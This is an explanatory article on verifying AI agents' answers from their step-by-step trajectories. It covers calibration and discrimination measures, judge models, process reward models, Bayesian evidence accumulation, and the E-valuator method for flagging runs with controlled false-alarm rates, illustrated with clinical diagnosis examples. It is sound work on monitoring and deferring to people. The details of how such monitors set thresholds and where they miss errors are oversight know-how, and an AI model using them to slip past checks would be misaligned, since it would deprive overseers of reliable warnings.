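# Estimating from an AI agent's steps whether its answer is correct, and when to defer to a person

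## Deciding whether to accept an agent's answer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a search or requesting a test, and uses the result to decide what to do next, until it gives an answer. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong without being noticeable in the answer itself. People who use agents for serious work therefore need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, and a rule for which answers to use and which to hand to a person.

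Clinical diagnosis is a typical case. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a patient with acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. The agent reads the patient's history, orders a physical examination, laboratory tests and a CT scan, and then diagnoses diverticulitis. Someone must then decide whether to act on that diagnosis, and the agent's steps help with the decision. GLEAN, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, compares each step with clinical guidelines to estimate the probability that the diagnosis is right. The history fits the guidelines for the disease, but the findings on abdominal tenderness and fever conflict with them, and the estimate drops to 0.5. The laboratory results bring it back up, and the scan raises it further.

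An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations, ending in the answer. If $a_t$ is the action and $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, a trajectory of $T$ steps is $\tau_{1:T} = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T)$. Its first $t$ steps form a prefix, $\tau_{1:t}$, and $y$ is the final answer. The formal definition of a trajectory in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also includes the state of the environment, part of which the agent can see only through its tools, so an answer can be wrong because of a fact that no step revealed.

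A binary label $Z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For the diagnosis agent, $Z = 1$ when the final diagnosis matches the patient's disease in the dataset. This label counts a lucky guess as correct and doesn't distinguish a near miss from a dangerous error. The decision whether to accept the answer has to be made without knowing $Z$, so a verifier has to estimate it. A verifier is a model or procedure that scores the steps or the answer without knowing the right answer. It uses step signals, which are numbers attached to individual steps that bear on whether the answer will be correct.

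The system usually accepts an answer when the verifier's confidence is at or above an acceptance threshold, and otherwise defers, passing the case to a person. Suppose a hospital runs the agent on 200 patients, accepts 120 diagnoses, and later finds that 6 of those were wrong. Coverage, the share of cases accepted, is 60%. Selective risk, the share of accepted cases that are wrong, is 5%. The other 80 cases go to clinicians, who need time to review them and also make some mistakes. If the hospital accepted every diagnosis, selective risk would be one minus base accuracy, which is the share of all 200 diagnoses that are correct.

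### Calibration and discrimination

A useful confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination, and it can have either without the other. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% are correct. It discriminates well if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that a score that gives every answer the same probability, equal to the agent's overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish which answers to trust.

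Three measures are standard:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. One groups the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.
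- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and $Z$. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

In a hypothetical example, three verifiers score the same 100 trajectories, 60 of which are correct. The constant verifier gives every trajectory 0.6. The sorting verifier gives 0.9 to 50 trajectories, of which 45 are correct, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are correct. The overconfident verifier gives 0.99 to each of the 60 correct trajectories and 0.90 to each of the 40 wrong ones.

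| Verifier | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sorting | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The constant verifier is calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to accept, since any threshold accepts all of them or none. The sorting verifier is just as well calibrated, and a threshold of 0.8 picks out 50 cases with a 10% error rate. The overconfident verifier ranks the answers perfectly but has the worst Brier score, and the same threshold accepts all 40 wrong answers. This can be repaired with some labelled cases, which would show that answers it scores at 0.90 are wrong, so that its scores can be adjusted without changing the ranking. The constant verifier can't be repaired this way, because adjusting a constant score doesn't create a ranking.

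Both AUROC and ECE need careful interpretation. ECE depends on how the values are binned. If the overconfident verifier's two values fall into a single bin, its ECE is 0.35 rather than 0.37. That difference is trivial, but Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best. AUROC can be high for a score that only tracks trajectory length. Agent trajectories vary a lot in length, and if longer ones fail more often, any score that grows with length will look predictive.

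### Kinds of step signal

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. One can average the log-probabilities over a step without running the model again, but unusual wording lowers the average, as do doubtful claims. Oh and colleagues tested this signal on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with a simulated user and a set of tools, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks. The average negative log-probability predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.469 and 0.645, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

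Stated confidence only requires the agent to write a number next to each action, so it works with any model and takes very little extra computation. However, models tend to give high, round numbers, and the ranking is not much better than with token probabilities. In the same τ²-bench test, AUROC ranged from 0.523 to 0.685. In traces of up to 50 steps from four models, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a very weak baseline that used only the step number.

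A judge model gives a view from outside the agent's own run, although it can be the same model under a different prompt. One shows the judge the trajectory, asks a yes/no question about a step or an answer, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If YES has probability 0.6 and NO 0.2, the signal is 0.75, which is more informative than a bare "yes". The quality of the signal depends heavily on the information available to the judge. When Zhang and colleagues had the small open model Qwen2.5-7B judge diagnoses by an agent built on the same model, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 across three abdominal diseases. The Brier scores, 0.34 to 0.41, were worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% gives on any data. Giving the judge a relevant clinical guideline raised AUROC to between 0.76 and 0.85.

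In the same experiment, one judge was better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination on cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. A judge that wrote out a score without a guideline had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.64, while the yes/no judge with a guideline had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.76. The second judge is better for deciding which diagnoses to review first, despite its larger calibration error.

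Process reward models are verifiers trained specifically to score intermediate steps. They need many labelled steps, and labels are expensive when only an expert can supply them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that such a model may reward steps that look plausible instead of steps that are valid. Most of the work on these models so far is in mathematics. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), process reward models are hardest to build for the agents that most need step-level evaluation. It proposes deriving step scores by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with the reference model it started from, which avoids training a separate reward model. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels with human judgements of how effective each step was, for agents that use tools in a range of environments.

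Using a process reward model trained for a related task is risky. Zhang and colleagues tested Med-PRM, which was trained on medical question answering, on the diagnosis trajectories. Across the three diseases and two agents, its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 and its ECE from 0.30 to 0.58. The training did not carry over well, apparently because answering medical questions differs too much from multi-step diagnosis.

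Measuring agreement among repeated runs requires no access to the model's internals. Self-consistency runs the agent several times on the same case and uses the share of runs that reach an answer as the confidence in that answer. A variant, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. With 16 runs per case and the smaller agent, self-consistency reached an AUROC of 0.90 on diverticulitis but 0.76 on pancreatitis. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the harder diseases to errors that the agent repeats across runs, which comparing runs cannot reveal.

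Sixteen runs also cost sixteen times as much as one, and Oh and colleagues consider this infeasible for long interactions. The method suits recorded patient data, where every test result is already on file, but an agent that orders real scans cannot order them sixteen times. An alternative is to resample a single action and check whether the samples agree, but it is hard to tell when two actions are the same. Two different database queries may return the same rows, and an identical query may return different results once the database has changed.

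Tools sometimes provide feedback that does not depend on a model's judgment. A coding agent can run tests, and a checker can confirm that a click in a computer-use task had its intended effect. Where such checks exist, they are probably the best evidence available, though they are usually partial. Lin and colleagues note that a tool call with a plausible but wrong argument can return a result that looks valid. A diagnosis agent gets less feedback of this kind. A laboratory returns a white-cell count, which is evidence about the patient, but no instrument measures whether the diagnosis is correct.

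Which of these signals a developer can use depends partly on the model provider, because several leading providers now withhold token probabilities. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning is switched off, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why these models returned no token probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return them. As of October 2025, Anthropic's interface for software written to OpenAI's format ignored requests for token probabilities and left that field of the response empty.

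If a model doesn't expose its token probabilities, a developer can't use them to assess the agent's answer, get a yes/no probability from the same model acting as judge, or compare a trained model's probabilities with those of its reference model. Stated confidence, repeated runs, tool feedback and a judge that writes its score as text still work. A developer can also give the trajectory to a separate open-weight judge or process reward model, whose probabilities are visible, if the rules on the data allow it. Zhang and colleagues used open models for both the agents and the judges because the terms of their hospital dataset restrict the use of commercial ones.

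### A correct step and a correct answer

The term "process reward model" has more than one definition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the model's output as the probability that step $t$ is itself correct, given the problem and the steps so far, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer.

An agent can take reasonable steps and still reach a wrong answer, or take a poor step and still reach the right one. For example, one agent might take a careful history and order sensible blood tests and an ultrasound, but name the wrong disease because it never ordered the CT scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Each step it took was defensible. Another agent might order an irrelevant test, then order the scan and get the diagnosis right. A verifier that scored only whether each step was correct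 would score the first agent higher. It should instead estimate the probability that the final answer is correct, because the person deciding whether to treat the patient needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right, and selective risk counts wrong answers regardless of the steps behind them.

Final correctness is also easier to label. It takes one comparison per trajectory, whereas step labels require an expert to read every step and a convention for what counts as success. Lin and colleagues describe two conventions. Under the first, a step is successful if it achieves its local goal. An observer can often check this at the time, but it doesn't determine the outcome, since an agent may retry a failed call or revise its plan. Under the second, a step is successful if some continuation from that point could still end well. This ties the step to the outcome, but nobody can observe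 it while the agent is running, and estimating it is about as hard as the original problem.

None of this makes judgements about individual steps worthless. They can show a reviewer where a trajectory went wrong, and they are evidence about the final answer, as long as someone has measured on labelled trajectories how strongly the two are related. For a verifier that runs after the agent has answered, the quantity to estimate from them is

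$$p_t = P(Z = 1 \mid \tau_{1:t}, y),$$

the probability that the answer is correct given the first $t$ steps and the answer itself. Including $y$ makes a difference. Before the agent has answered, a history that fits three diseases supports only a vague forecast of whether the agent will get it right. Once the agent has named diverticulitis, the verifier can go back to that history and assess how well it supports diverticulitis in particular. The decision to accept or defer uses $p_T$, the value after the last step.

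## Adding up evidence step by step with Bayes' rule

In the diverticulitis case, the estimate fell after the physical examination and recovered after the laboratory results and the scan. Bayes' rule determines how far each step should move the estimate. For each step, the rule uses one number, the probability of that step if the final answer is correct divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

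Suppose a verifier already has $p_{t-1}$, the probability that the answer is correct given the first $t-1$ steps. It then takes in $x_t = (a_t, o_t)$, the action and observation of step $t$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid \tau_{1:t-1}, Z = 1)\; p_{t-1}}{P(x_t \mid \tau_{1:t-1})}.$$

Every probability here is also conditional on the answer $y$, which the formulas omit to stay readable. The probability that the answer is wrong, $1 - p_t$, has the same form, with $Z = 0$ in place of $Z = 1$ and $1 - p_{t-1}$ in place of $p_{t-1}$. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

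$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}} + \log\frac{P(x_t \mid \tau_{1:t-1}, Z = 1)}{P(x_t \mid \tau_{1:t-1}, Z = 0)}.$$

Here $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that the answer is correct, and its logarithm is the log-odds. The fraction in the last term is the likelihood ratio of step $t$. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use this equation as the starting point for GLEAN.

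The sum also needs a starting value, $p_0$. A hospital could use the share of the agent's past diverticulitis diagnoses that turned out to be correct. If that share is 0.60 and the four steps have the illustrative ratios below, the estimate develops like this:

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Log-odds | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| History | 2 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
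| Physical examination | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory results | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CT scan | 6 | 12 | 2.48 | 0.92 |

The history and the laboratory results have the same likelihood ratio, so each adds 0.69 to the log-odds, even though one raises the probability by 15 percentage points and the other by 17. The four ratios multiply to 8, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 12.

### Counting the same evidence twice

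Suppose the agent takes a fifth step after the scan and writes a summary that repeats the radiologist's report. Read in isolation, the summary looks as favourable as the scan did. A verifier that also gives it a ratio of 6 arrives at odds of 72, or a probability of 0.99. The summary adds no new information about the patient, but the stated chance of error drops from 7.7% to 1.4%. With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, the hospital would act on a diagnosis that it should have sent to a clinician.

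Conditioning on the earlier steps prevents this. The ratio should compare how probable the summary is in correct and wrong trajectories that already contain the same scan report. An agent that has just read the report will summarise it in much the same way in both cases, so the ratio is close to 1 and the summary adds almost no evidence.

Findings often overlap only partly. Fever and a high white-cell count are both signs of inflammation. Suppose each appears in 60% of correct trajectories and 30% of wrong ones, so each has a ratio of 2 by itself. Suppose also that among trajectories with fever, the white-cell count is high in 80% of the correct ones and 64% of the wrong ones. After the verifier counts the fever, the white-cell count has a ratio of only 1.25, so the two findings together multiply the odds by 2.5 instead of 4. Two findings can also multiply the odds by more than the product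 of their separate ratios, so no fixed discount corrects for dependence.

It is also easy to double count with a verifier that reads the whole trajectory so far. Its score after the third step already reflects the first two, so adding up the scores counts the early steps repeatedly. In the table above, the four log-odds after the starting value add up to 4.28, which again corresponds to 0.99, even though no step repeats another. One has to subtract the log-odds before a step from the log-odds after it to get that step's own contribution. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the general identity for a history $h$ and a new item $x$:

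$$\frac{p(x \mid h)}{q(x \mid h)} = \frac{p(h, x)/q(h, x)}{p(h)/q(h)}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ can stand for probabilities in correct and wrong trajectories, respectively. A classifier that sees the history and the new item together estimates the numerator on the right. This estimate must be divided by the ratio for the history alone before the result is added to a running total.

Chen and colleagues also note that errors in the estimated log ratios add up along the trajectory. If each of 20 estimates is 0.1 too high, the final log-odds are 2 too high, which multiplies the odds by about 7. Independent errors centred on zero would partly cancel, but a judge model that overestimates the log ratio at one step probably overestimates it at the next.

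### What can replace the true ratios

Nobody can compute the true ratios for an agent that writes free text. A step may consist of a paragraph of reasoning and a page of radiology findings. Estimating its probability by counting would require many correct and many wrong trajectories with exactly the same history, and such histories almost never recur. The agent's token probabilities can't replace these counts because they give the probability of an action after a certain history, but not separately for trajectories that end in correct and wrong answers. They also don't cover the observations, which come from the patient and the laboratory.

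One way around this is to estimate the probability of success before and after each step, since the difference in log-odds is the step's contribution. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this by restarting coding agents from intermediate points in failed runs and measuring how often they then succeeded. They used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and built success curves for 47 failed runs of one open-weight agent and 60 of another.

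The curves often did not match judgements about individual steps. Four leading models had marked the steps where they thought the runs went wrong, but the probability of success did not drop at 66% of those steps. A step that looks like a mistake therefore need not have a likelihood ratio below 1. The agent may already have had no chance of success, or it may be able to recover.

Restarts take too much computation for routine use. Ten restarts from each of 20 steps would take 200 partial runs to assess a single trajectory. Restarts also measure whether a new attempt from a given step would succeed, which is not quite the same as whether the agent's existing answer is correct.

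An easier approach is to reduce each step to a score. GLEAN adds up the log-odds of a judge's guideline ratings and fits the total to labelled outcomes. E-valuator, a method for monitoring agents while they run, estimates the likelihood ratio of the scores, which is closer to Bayes' rule. Estimating this ratio is feasible because a score is a single number, and a few hundred labelled runs can be enough to learn how its values differ between correct and wrong answers. However, this approach loses any information about the step that the score doesn't capture.

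### Wald's sequential test

E-valuator builds on the sequential probability ratio test, a method from factory quality control that Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test lets an inspector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The inspector examines items from a batch one at a time and multiplies their likelihood ratios until the running product crosses an upper or lower limit. The inspector accepts one hypothesis about the batch if it crosses the upper limit and the other hypothesis if it crosses the lower one. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are about 19 and 1/19.

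In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with equal or lower error rates. In the diagnosis example, the product is 2, 0.67, 1.33 and then 8, so it never crosses either limit. An inspector would then take another item, but the agent has finished its work, so there are no more steps to observe.

An agent's steps depend on each other, unlike items from a production line. According to Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, Wald's bounds on the error rates hold even without independence. He needed independence only to ensure that the test ends and to make the ratio easy to calculate.

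The ratio is hard to obtain when the observations depend on each other and their probabilities are unknown. Ebihara and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it for video, assuming that each frame depends only on the $N$ frames before it. Their formula adds the log-odds from overlapping windows of $N+1$ frames and subtracts the log-odds from the $N$ frames that neighbouring windows share, so that shared frames count only once.

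### How E-valuator works

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, treat the sequence of verifier scores from a run as a draw from one of two distributions. The density $p_1$ describes score sequences from runs that end in a correct answer, and $p_0$ describes those from runs that end in a wrong one. The verifier can be any model that produces a score after each step. With scores $S_1, \ldots, S_t$, the evidence against the run is

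$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}.$$

E-valuator flags the run as soon as $M_t$ exceeds a threshold. Each ratio has wrong answers in the numerator, the inverse of the diagnosis example, so a high $M_t$ is evidence that the answer is wrong. If the scores carried the same evidence as the steps in that example, $M_t$ would go from 1 to 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.125. The run would be most likely to be flagged after the physical examination, when $M_t$ is highest.

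The aim is to limit the false alarm rate, the share of runs with correct answers that the monitor flags at any step (unlike selective risk, which is a share of the accepted answers). A calibrated score alone does not limit this rate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the rest 0.5, and both probabilities are accurate. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 of the 99,000 with the low score are correct, and so are 500 of the 1,000 with the high score. Flagging every run with a score of 0.01 or less therefore flags 495 of the 995 correct runs, or about half, rather than the 1% that the threshold might suggest.

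**Estimating the ratio.** Since $p_0$ and $p_1$ are unknown, E-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled runs. For each step $t$, it fits a classifier, in most of the experiments a simple logistic regression, that takes all the scores so far and outputs $\hat g_t$, the estimated probability that the answer will be correct. Bayes' rule converts this into a ratio:

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1 - \hat g_t}{\hat g_t} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi_1}{1 - \hat\pi_1},$$

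where $\hat\pi_1$ is the share of labelled runs with a correct answer. If that share is 60% and the classifier's output is 0.2, the ratio is $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The second factor removes the base rate, leaving only the evidence from the scores.

Each classifier uses the whole sequence of scores, so it can learn that low scores tend to follow low scores and doesn't have to treat the second as new evidence. Run length also affects the ratio. The classifier for step 10 learns only from runs that lasted at least 10 steps, whereas $\hat\pi_1$ comes from all runs. If long runs fail more often, $\hat M_t$ tends to rise just because the agent is still working.

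A monitor that checks a run 20 times has 20 chances to flag a correct run by accident. If the ratio $M_t$ were exact, a fixed threshold would be enough to control these false alarms. For example, suppose a verifier gives each step a low or high score, independently of the other steps, and that 20% of scores are low in correct runs and 60% in wrong ones. A low score multiplies $M_t$ by 3 and a high score multiplies it by 0.5. In a correct run, the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the average value of $M_t$ stays the same however long the run lasts.

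The same holds for dependent scores if the ratio at each step is conditional on the earlier scores. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale. A martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero is one kind of e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, which here means the answer is correct, the average value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when one decides to stop.

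By Ville's inequality, such a process has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. If we stop every correct run when $M_t$ reaches 20, the average final value is still at most 1, so at most one run in 20 can have reached 20. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how many steps the agent takes.

The exact ratio also grows fastest of all e-processes in wrong runs, measured by its average logarithm. This advantage depends on having the right alternative hypothesis. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which an event occurs 55% of the time but has a probability of 80% under the alternative. It explains that a test using such an alternative can fail to detect that the original hypothesis is false, even though it still limits false alarms.

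**Taking the threshold from successful runs.** An estimated ratio need not be a martingale, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ no longer guarantees a limit on how many correct runs are flagged. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set aside half of the labelled runs, keep those with correct answers, and record the highest value that $\hat M_t$ reaches in each. E-valuator flags a run when its highest value exceeds the threshold, so a threshold at or above the true 95th percentile of the highest values for correct runs would flag at most 5% of them.

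The sample gives only an estimate of that percentile, so the method leaves a margin. It sorts the $n$ maxima and picks the lowest one whose probability of falling below the true percentile is at most $\delta$. With 200 correct runs and $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, this is the fifth-highest maximum. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of labelled runs, the false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds even if the classifiers are poor, though they will then catch fewer wrong answers. It requires future runs to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

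With too few correct runs, even the highest maximum might be too low. All $n$ maxima fall below the true percentile with a probability of up to $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the method needs

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, E-valuator needs at least 59 correct runs to set a finite threshold. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and never flags anything. These 59 runs must come from the half of the labelled runs reserved for setting the threshold, so an agent with a base accuracy of 60% needs about 200 labelled runs in total.

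In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter version that holds the overall false alarm rate, including the chance of an unlucky sample, at a target. They assign 90% of the target to $\alpha$ and 10% to $\delta$. With a 5% target, setting the threshold requires at least 116 correct runs.

A hospital that decides only after the agent has answered does not need a threshold for repeated checks. It can use the final classifier's output to estimate $p_T$, preferably with scores from a verifier that has seen the answer.

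### E-valuator in tests

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 judged their runs by writing a probability after each tool call. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, with a trained process reward model as its verifier.

| Dataset | Task | Agent | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
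| GSM8K | School mathematics | Aviary | 0.602 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | Aviary | 0.654 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | OctoTools | 0.700 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.692 |
| AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.624 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.592 |

The experiments used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, over 50 random splits. They compared E-valuator with four baselines. Two flag a run when the verifier's score drops below $\alpha$, one using the raw score and the other a recalibrated score. The third applies the threshold from successful runs to the raw scores, without estimating a ratio. The fourth, randomized Ville, uses E-valuator's estimated ratio with the theoretical threshold $1/\alpha$, which it lowers by a random factor at the final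 step.

E-valuator kept the false alarm rate within the target on all six datasets. Among the methods that did so, it had the highest or equal highest power, the share of wrong runs that a monitor flags. Randomized Ville exceeded the target on four datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. On HotpotQA, with a target of 0.4, the results were:

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
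|---|---|---|
| Raw score below $\alpha$ | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Randomized Ville | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw score, threshold from successful runs | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The last two rows somewhat overstate the benefit of the estimated ratio. The raw-score method flagged far fewer correct runs than the target allowed, and it would have caught more wrong runs if it had flagged as many correct ones as allowed. Its verifier wrote probabilities as text, and if most of these were a few round numbers, the threshold could only move in large jumps.

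A target of 0.4 is also loose. It may be tolerable if a flag only sends the answer to a person, but it is harmful if a flag ends the run and loses the answer. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues measured this harm by stopping every flagged run. Token use fell to 84% of the original, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of its original level. The raw, recalibrated and threshold-only verifiers needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. However, skipping 16% of the problems at random would also save about 16% of the tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers, so E-valuator's gain over chance was small here. The paper's introduction reports a better result on one dataset, up to 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens.

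Part of the saving comes from early flags. With a target of 0.3 on MATH, E-valuator flagged wrong runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the baselines. Many of the flags on MATH came right after the first step, which Sadhuka and colleagues take to mean that the agent's first action matters a lot. Another possible explanation is that the first step mostly shows how hard the problem is.

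Evidence from coding agents favours the second explanation. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same software issue. The first 20,000 tokens of a run modestly improved the ranking of runs across different issues. Between successful and failed attempts at the same issue, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance.

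Knowing that a task is hard helps decide whether to accept an answer, since answers to hard tasks are wrong more often. It helps much less in deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again, because the task would be the same. When Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the runs under shared token budgets, letting the agent continue solved more issues at a lower average cost than either random or score-guided restarts in 216 of 224 settings.

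Signals from inside the model may give better early warnings. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, and these classifiers predicted failure from the first round of interaction. They set a separate cutoff for each early round so that a chosen share of the runs that would succeed passes every cutoff. With a target share of 90%, this saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more compute than the best single cutoff. The method requires access to the activations, whereas E-valuator needs only scores.

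An independent test casts doubt on whether the estimated ratio is worth the extra work. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw scores, calibrated on the same labelled runs. They monitored MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. On Mistral, the version of E-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded its false alarm limit when that limit was set to 0.05 or 0.1. The version with a threshold set from successful runs stayed within its limit, but had about the same power as a single threshold with a comparable guarantee.

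The single threshold also flagged wrong solutions earlier, after about half of the steps, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite. The average delay includes only the wrong solutions that a method catches, so catching additional ones late makes the average longer. The choice of verifier may also matter, because Schirmer and colleagues used a newer process reward model, and modelling the sequence of scores helps less the better the raw scores already separate correct from wrong runs. The verifier was weaker on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful output, and there E-valuator with the threshold from successful runs had the highest power.

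## Simple rules for combining step scores

E-valuator needs labelled runs to learn how the scores of correct and wrong answers differ. A fixed rule uses the same formula for every run to reduce the step scores $c_1, \ldots, c_T$ to one number. The scores come from a verifier or the agent itself, and labelled runs are needed only to choose a threshold for that number.

Five common rules for combining step scores are the product of all scores, the minimum, the mean, the last score, and the worst-tail average, which is the mean of the lowest few scores. The table applies them to two made-up runs. The short run has ten steps: eight score 0.95, one in the middle scores 0.40, and the last scores 0.90. The long run has thirty steps, all scoring 0.95.

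| Rule | Formula | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t c_t$ | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | $\min_t c_t$ | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t$ | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Last step | $c_T$ | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Worst-tail average | mean of the lowest 20% | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Only the product ranks the short run higher, even though that run contains the one doubtful step. If steps fail independently, the product is the probability that every step is right. It is also the probability that the answer is correct if, in addition, any wrong step makes the answer wrong and a run with no wrong steps always succeeds. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the product to approximate the probability that a run is still free of critical errors.

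No factor is above 1, so the product can never rise as the run goes on. Twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36, and fifty to 0.08. The log-odds sum can rise, as it did in the diagnosis example after a favourable CT scan. The product also magnifies small errors in the scores. If the true figure is 0.97 per step instead of 0.95, the product over twenty steps should be 0.54 instead of 0.36. Taking the $T$th root removes the effect of length, but the result is the geometric mean of the step scores and no longer estimates the chance that the whole run is right.

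The minimum scores a run by its weakest step. It doesn't require independence, but a single misjudged step can decide the result, and a long run has more chances to contain one. If each step has a 2% chance of wrongly scoring below 0.5, this happens at least once in 18% of ten-step runs and 64% of fifty-step runs. The mean can hide a serious error in a long run. If one step out of fifty drops from 0.95 to 0.05, the mean falls by less than 0.02, even if that step was fatal. The worst-tail average lies between the two, equalling the minimum when the tail is one step and the mean when it includes every step.

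How informative the last score is depends on what it measures. An agent that states its confidence at the end has the whole run in its context, so its stated confidence can already reflect the earlier steps, whereas the token probabilities of the last message describe only that message.

The choice of rule can strongly affect how well token probabilities predict success. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) scored runs by five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, taking the first turn's score, the last turn's, the mean or the minimum. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the probability of Qwen3.5-9B's chosen action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.23 using the first turn and 0.73 using the mean. For GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first turn gave 0.61 and the mean 0.38. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each set had only 50 to 200 tasks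 and the margin of error was typically about ±0.10, or more where nearly all runs had the same outcome. In most settings, the best method that needed little computation was to ask the model once, at the agent's final action, whether the whole run had succeeded.

### Why calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated product

The product of the step scores can be badly wrong even if every score is calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. The run succeeds only if both steps do. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half of the time, so a score of 1/2 is calibrated for each. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2. If instead step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the scores are still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

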